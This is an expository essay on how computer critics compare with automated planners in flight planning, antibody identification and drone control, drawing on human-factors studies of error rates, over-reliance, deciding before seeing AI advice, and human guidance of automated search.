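On the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, a comparative critic could have discouraged pilots from taking the better western route. If it used the same search as Smith's testbed and computed the eastern route through the gap between the storms, it would warn pilots who drew the western route but not those who drew the eastern one. An analytical critic with a rule against flying between two severe storms would warn pilots who drew the eastern route, even if it couldn't find a good route itself.

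Comparative critics also have trouble when a problem has several good answers. Experienced pilots disagreed about whether to pass north or south of the storm on the way to New Orleans. A critic that had computed the northern detour would have warned everyone who chose the southern one. Irandoust describes a milder design used in a planning program for San Francisco's water department. The program commented on the user's plan and offered its own as an alternative.

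Analytical critics usually interrupt more because they check the work as it proceeds, while a comparative critic has to wait for a nearly finished answer. Waiting also has a drawback, since a technologist who wrongly rules out K at the start may spend the rest of the analysis looking for an antibody that isn't there.

### Why gaps in a critic's knowledge can do less harm

A program whose designers left out turbulence may lead a pilot onto a rough route if it recommends routes. If it only checks routes the pilot has drawn, it will fail to warn of a rough one, but on this point the pilot is no worse off than without the program.

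A simple formula shows when this reasoning holds. Let e be the share of cases in which the person's own plan is wrong, and d the share of those errors that the person corrects because of the critic. Let w be the share of sound plans that trigger a mistaken warning, and y the share of mistaken warnings that persuade the person to replace a sound plan with a bad one. The share of final plans that are wrong is then

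e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × w × y

The table applies the formula to some invented figures:

| Situation | e | d | w | y | Final plans that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Critic that knows the case well | 10% | 80% | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Critic with a gap in its knowledge | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Critic with a false rule | 10% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 23.5% |
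| Critic with a gap, careless user | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A critic with a gap in its knowledge does no harm here because it displays nothing. A critic with a false rule more than doubles the errors because its objections lead people to abandon sound plans. Incomplete knowledge is therefore safe only if the critic displays nothing as a result, but in practice a missing fact often makes another rule false. For example, the rule for crossing off antibodies fails for a weak antibody, which may not react visibly with a sample that carries its antigen. A program that lacks this exception will raise mistaken objections.

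Mistaken warnings do harm even if nobody acts on them. When users rarely make errors, most of a critic's warnings can be false alarms, as with a detector of unfamiliar flights, and users may reasonably start to dismiss every warning.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when users wait for the critic to find their mistakes. This carelessness is hard to detect on cases the critic covers well. Even if the user is wrong 25% of the time, the final error rate is about 5.4%, compared with 10% for a careful person working alone. An airline would see fewer errors overall and conclude that the critic was a success. But on a case the critic doesn't cover, the same user would make two and a half times as many errors as they did before they started relying on it.

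### The antibody-identification studies

Smith, whose group ran the flight-planning experiments, also worked with a team that tested critics in blood banks. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, describe a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. (The study dates from the 1990s, and 2020 is the year of the online edition.) One version of the program completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, while the other monitored and criticized the technologists' work as they did the whole analysis themselves.

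The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the critic. The technologists chose when to use it, but that control did not protect them. Similarly, on the flight to San Antonio, pilots who had to request a route also sometimes accepted the bad one.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a later experiment in which two groups of technologists were given the same four cases, one group with a critic and the other with no computer support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). It also did better on a case for which the program lacked some of the necessary knowledge, but that difference was only a trend, which chance could plausibly explain.

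The overall result is very strong evidence that this critic reduced errors, but most of the cases were ones it could handle. The evidence from the difficult case is much weaker. Each participant has only one chance to make a mistake on a single case, so even a large improvement can fail to reach statistical significance. In an invented example with 20 people in each group, a drop from eight errors to three would give a p-value of about 0.16 on Fisher's exact test.

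A poor recommendation from an automated aid tends to make people do worse than they would without it, but the critic showed no sign of this on the difficult case. Guerlain and colleagues attribute the difference to the technologists doing the task themselves, which gave them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. For example, a technologist might keep a weak antibody on the list because some of the reactions were faint. If the critic flags this, the technologist already has a reason to disagree. An automated program could cross off the antibody before the technologist had thought about it.

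The pilot study compares a critic with automation, while the later study compares a critic with no aid. A stronger test would compare all three conditions in similar groups and include many cases beyond the program's knowledge.

#### From the blood bank to the dispatch desk

In both antibody identification and flight planning, trained professionals combine many pieces of information, and a program can reason correctly from incomplete knowledge to a wrong answer. But *Human Centered Design Decision Support Systems*, by Smith, Beatty and colleagues, describes users, their tasks and the setting as inherently intertwined. So a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

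The antibodies in a blood sample don't change during the analysis, and a later test can show whether the technologist found them. *Alloantibody Identification*, a practical guide for laboratories, recommends a multistep flow chart for the work and further study by a reference laboratory for more complex cases. A flow chart is easy to turn into rules for a critic. A dispatcher has no such chart for deciding whether a gap between two storms will stay open, and no equivalent of a reference laboratory for difficult cases.

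Irandoust cites researchers who doubted that critics would work well in complex fields such as medical diagnosis, because the necessary knowledge is hard to specify. The success of AIDA suggests that critics can work for medical tasks that are narrow and have clear procedures.

Parts of flight planning are like that. The crew that diverted to Columbus had not checked the notices about construction on the runway. A critic could check every alternate airport against the current notices and warn the crew before departure, needing no information about storms. The check would be much less helpful if the airport had closed the runway without issuing a notice.

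### Critics that respond to written reasons

Older critiquing programs could check only what the user entered in a form the program recognized. With a language model, people can write their reasons in ordinary sentences and ask for comments. A dispatcher might write, "I am going east because the gap should stay open until four," and get a reply questioning that forecast, even if the designers never wrote a rule for that gap.

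*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares an assistant that gives feedback on users' written reasoning with one that makes direct recommendations. The feedback tended to make people think through their reasons more thoroughly and revealed blind spots. But some participants found it too general, and one didn't know what to do instead of the original plan. Specific recommendations were easier to act on but left less room for the user's own thinking. One participant reported giving the assistant more freedom than usual and thinking "even a bit less". Another said the recommendations had not reduced his reasoning.

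This is a serious problem for a critic in a cockpit. "Consider whether the forecast could be wrong" applies to every flight, so it soon becomes easy to ignore. "The gap may close, so go west" is easy to use, but the recommendation can be bad. A warning could be specific without recommending a course, for instance by stating that the route passes between two storms that are forecast to merge.

Srinivasan, Palani and Chang (2026), in *Criticality*, tested a more structured tool. It breaks the user's reasoning into parts, such as assumptions and consequences, and evaluates each part for clarity, logic and fairness. It also looks up evidence for every claim and labels that evidence supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a study with 13 people, the tool led to better decision rationales than ChatGPT 5 Pro did.

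A better rationale doesn't always mean a better decision, since someone can argue well for a route through the gap. Searching for contradictory evidence is still promising, because it can bring in facts that the user and the original planner both left out. It works only if the tool has access to a document or database containing those facts. The search may also take too long in an emergency. Professionals whom Srinivasan and colleagues consulted while designing the tool complained that ordinary language models gave overwhelmingly long answers and took time to align with their goals.

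### Deciding before the advice appears

A program can also withhold its usual recommendation until the person has made a decision, because seeing it early narrows what people pay attention to. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard form of this procedure in an experiment on predictions about people. Participants first read a profile, make a prediction and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction and explanation, and have to pick out the features it highlighted to show that they have read it. Finally, they give a second prediction and confidence rating. If there are several AI advisers, participants go through each one's advice in turn.

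The first answer also makes it possible to measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sorts the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and exactly one of them is right:

| First answer | AI's advice | Keeps first answer | Switches to the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

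An airline could fill in such a table by recording dispatchers' own routes before showing them a suggestion. It would learn much more from the table than from an acceptance rate, although someone would still have to judge which routes were right.

Deciding in advance can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 trials from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. For each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, if people at confidence 3 switched half the time, those at 4 would switch about 37% of the time and those at 5 about 25%.

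The analysis took into account whether the AI and the first answer were correct, so the result doesn't just reflect confident people being right more often. Confidence seems to make people more likely to keep their first answer, whether it is good or bad. This would help a pilot who had confidently chosen the western route to San Antonio and then saw the computer propose the gap, but it would do harm if the pilot had overlooked a headwind that the computer had accounted for. The analysis was exploratory. Everyone in it also answered before seeing the advice, so it doesn't show how people would behave if they saw the advice first.

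The most obvious drawback of deciding first is the extra time it takes. If a dispatcher needs an extra five minutes (an invented figure) to draw a route for each flight, planning 20 flights takes an extra 100 minutes. An airline could reduce the extra time by requiring an independent plan only for flights near storms, but that would miss dangers nobody had recognized. It could also ask for less than a full plan, such as which side of the storm to pass and what could make that choice fail.

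Another approach lets the AI make the plan but requires people to answer questions before they continue. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests several of them in AI-assisted writing. The researchers asked participants whether the questions made them think more critically about the AI's plan, whether the questions made the plan harder to understand, and which version they would keep in their daily work. Acceptance matters because users who find the questions annoying can learn to click through them.

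### Setting limits and comparing several plans

Setting limits for a computer search at least makes people think about what they want. But in Smith's testbed, pilots who set limits got back a finished route and examined it much as those who received one automatically did. Setting limits is planning only in a narrow sense, since the pilot can do it without looking closely at the map.

Showing several plans lets people compare them, which helps most when the plans rest on different assumptions. If a planner doesn't account for the chance that a forecast is wrong, its best three routes may all go through the same gap at slightly different altitudes. A more useful set would include the best route if the gap stays open and the best route if it closes, so the user can see that the choice depends on the forecast.

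Users can also build one of the alternatives themselves. In a drone-control system from MIT, the screen shows the current schedule, the computer's proposed schedule and a working schedule that the operator can change. The operator drags a task into the working schedule, and the computer tries to fit it in. If there isn't enough time or fuel, the computer removes it. Cummings, How and colleagues call these "what if" queries in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Operators can use them to see what they would give up by making a change before they commit to it. However, the display compares schedules only by area searched and tasks completed, so a danger outside those measures would not affect the comparison.

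### The objection that people search poorly

People who make the plan themselves may miss the best one. If a route has 20 segments and three sensible choices at each point, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes (3^20), even before considering altitudes. People can examine only a handful of them, and some pilots who had to sketch their own routes wasted a lot of fuel.

A computer doesn't have to examine all of these routes either. When a route's penalty is the sum of its segments' penalties, a method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can keep only the route with the lowest penalty found so far to each waypoint. It finds the best route quickly, but it considers only the factors in its formula. People are much better placed to notice that a factor is missing. The objection is therefore a good reason to use computer search, but not a reason to show its result first.

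A critic could run the search in the background while the pilot draws a route. If it found a route that used much less fuel, it could show the saving after the pilot had finished. It could check safety separately, using rules that don't depend on the computed route. Irandoust cites an attempt to combine comparative and analytical critiquing in this way for a medical program. The disadvantage in flight planning is that the pilot might have to draw a second route.

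#### Guiding an automated planner

The MIT drone experiment tested another division of work, in which the computer plans continuously and a person directs what it works on. The mission was much like the one in Clare and colleagues' experiment: four simulated vehicles (three aircraft and a boat) had to find, track and destroy targets. Each vehicle bid on a task according to how much that task would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task. The software could plan ten tasks for the four vehicles in less than a second.

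The planner was less capable when searching for new targets. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so it looked only four waypoints ahead. With eight possible moves at each step (an invented number), there would be 4,096 paths of four steps but more than a billion of ten. The planner could easily miss a distant unsearched area. The operator could mark such an area on the map, and the planner would then choose which vehicle to send and by what route.

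Cummings and colleagues compared nine people who worked with the planner this way to one operator who accepted every plan and never added a search area. A prompt to consider a new plan appeared every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Task | Effect of human guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Searching the area | Up to 30% more area with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Finding targets | Up to 50% more targets, and more than 20% more at every interval |
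| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Destroying hostile targets | No improvement (p = 0.97) |

Human guidance helped where the planner was shortsighted. People could judge which areas deserved attention and when to return to them, so they found more targets even when they didn't cover more ground. Tracking required fast, precise calculation, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. The rules for approaching a hostile target were clear, which left little for a person to improve.

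The 50% figure probably overstates what a typical operator would add. The experiment had 31 participants, but Cummings and colleagues based the figure on only the nine who followed the instruction to review the plans when prompted. Those nine performed better than the other 22, some of whom essentially ignored the automation. The figure also doesn't separate the benefit of changing the computer's plans from the benefit of adding search areas. The nine changed about 30% of the plans.

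They were busy only 44% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance had dropped in earlier studies, so they had time to give guidance. People don't always have that time. Cummings and colleagues mention earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation increased their own workload and worsened the whole system's performance.

The planner's main weakness was also easy to see because the map showed unsearched areas in gray, whereas a forecast that might be wrong has no such marking. A dispatcher could still restrict a flight planner to routes west of the storms and let it find the cheapest one. This would shrink the search and keep the most uncertain judgment with the dispatcher, who would have to make it before seeing a finished route.
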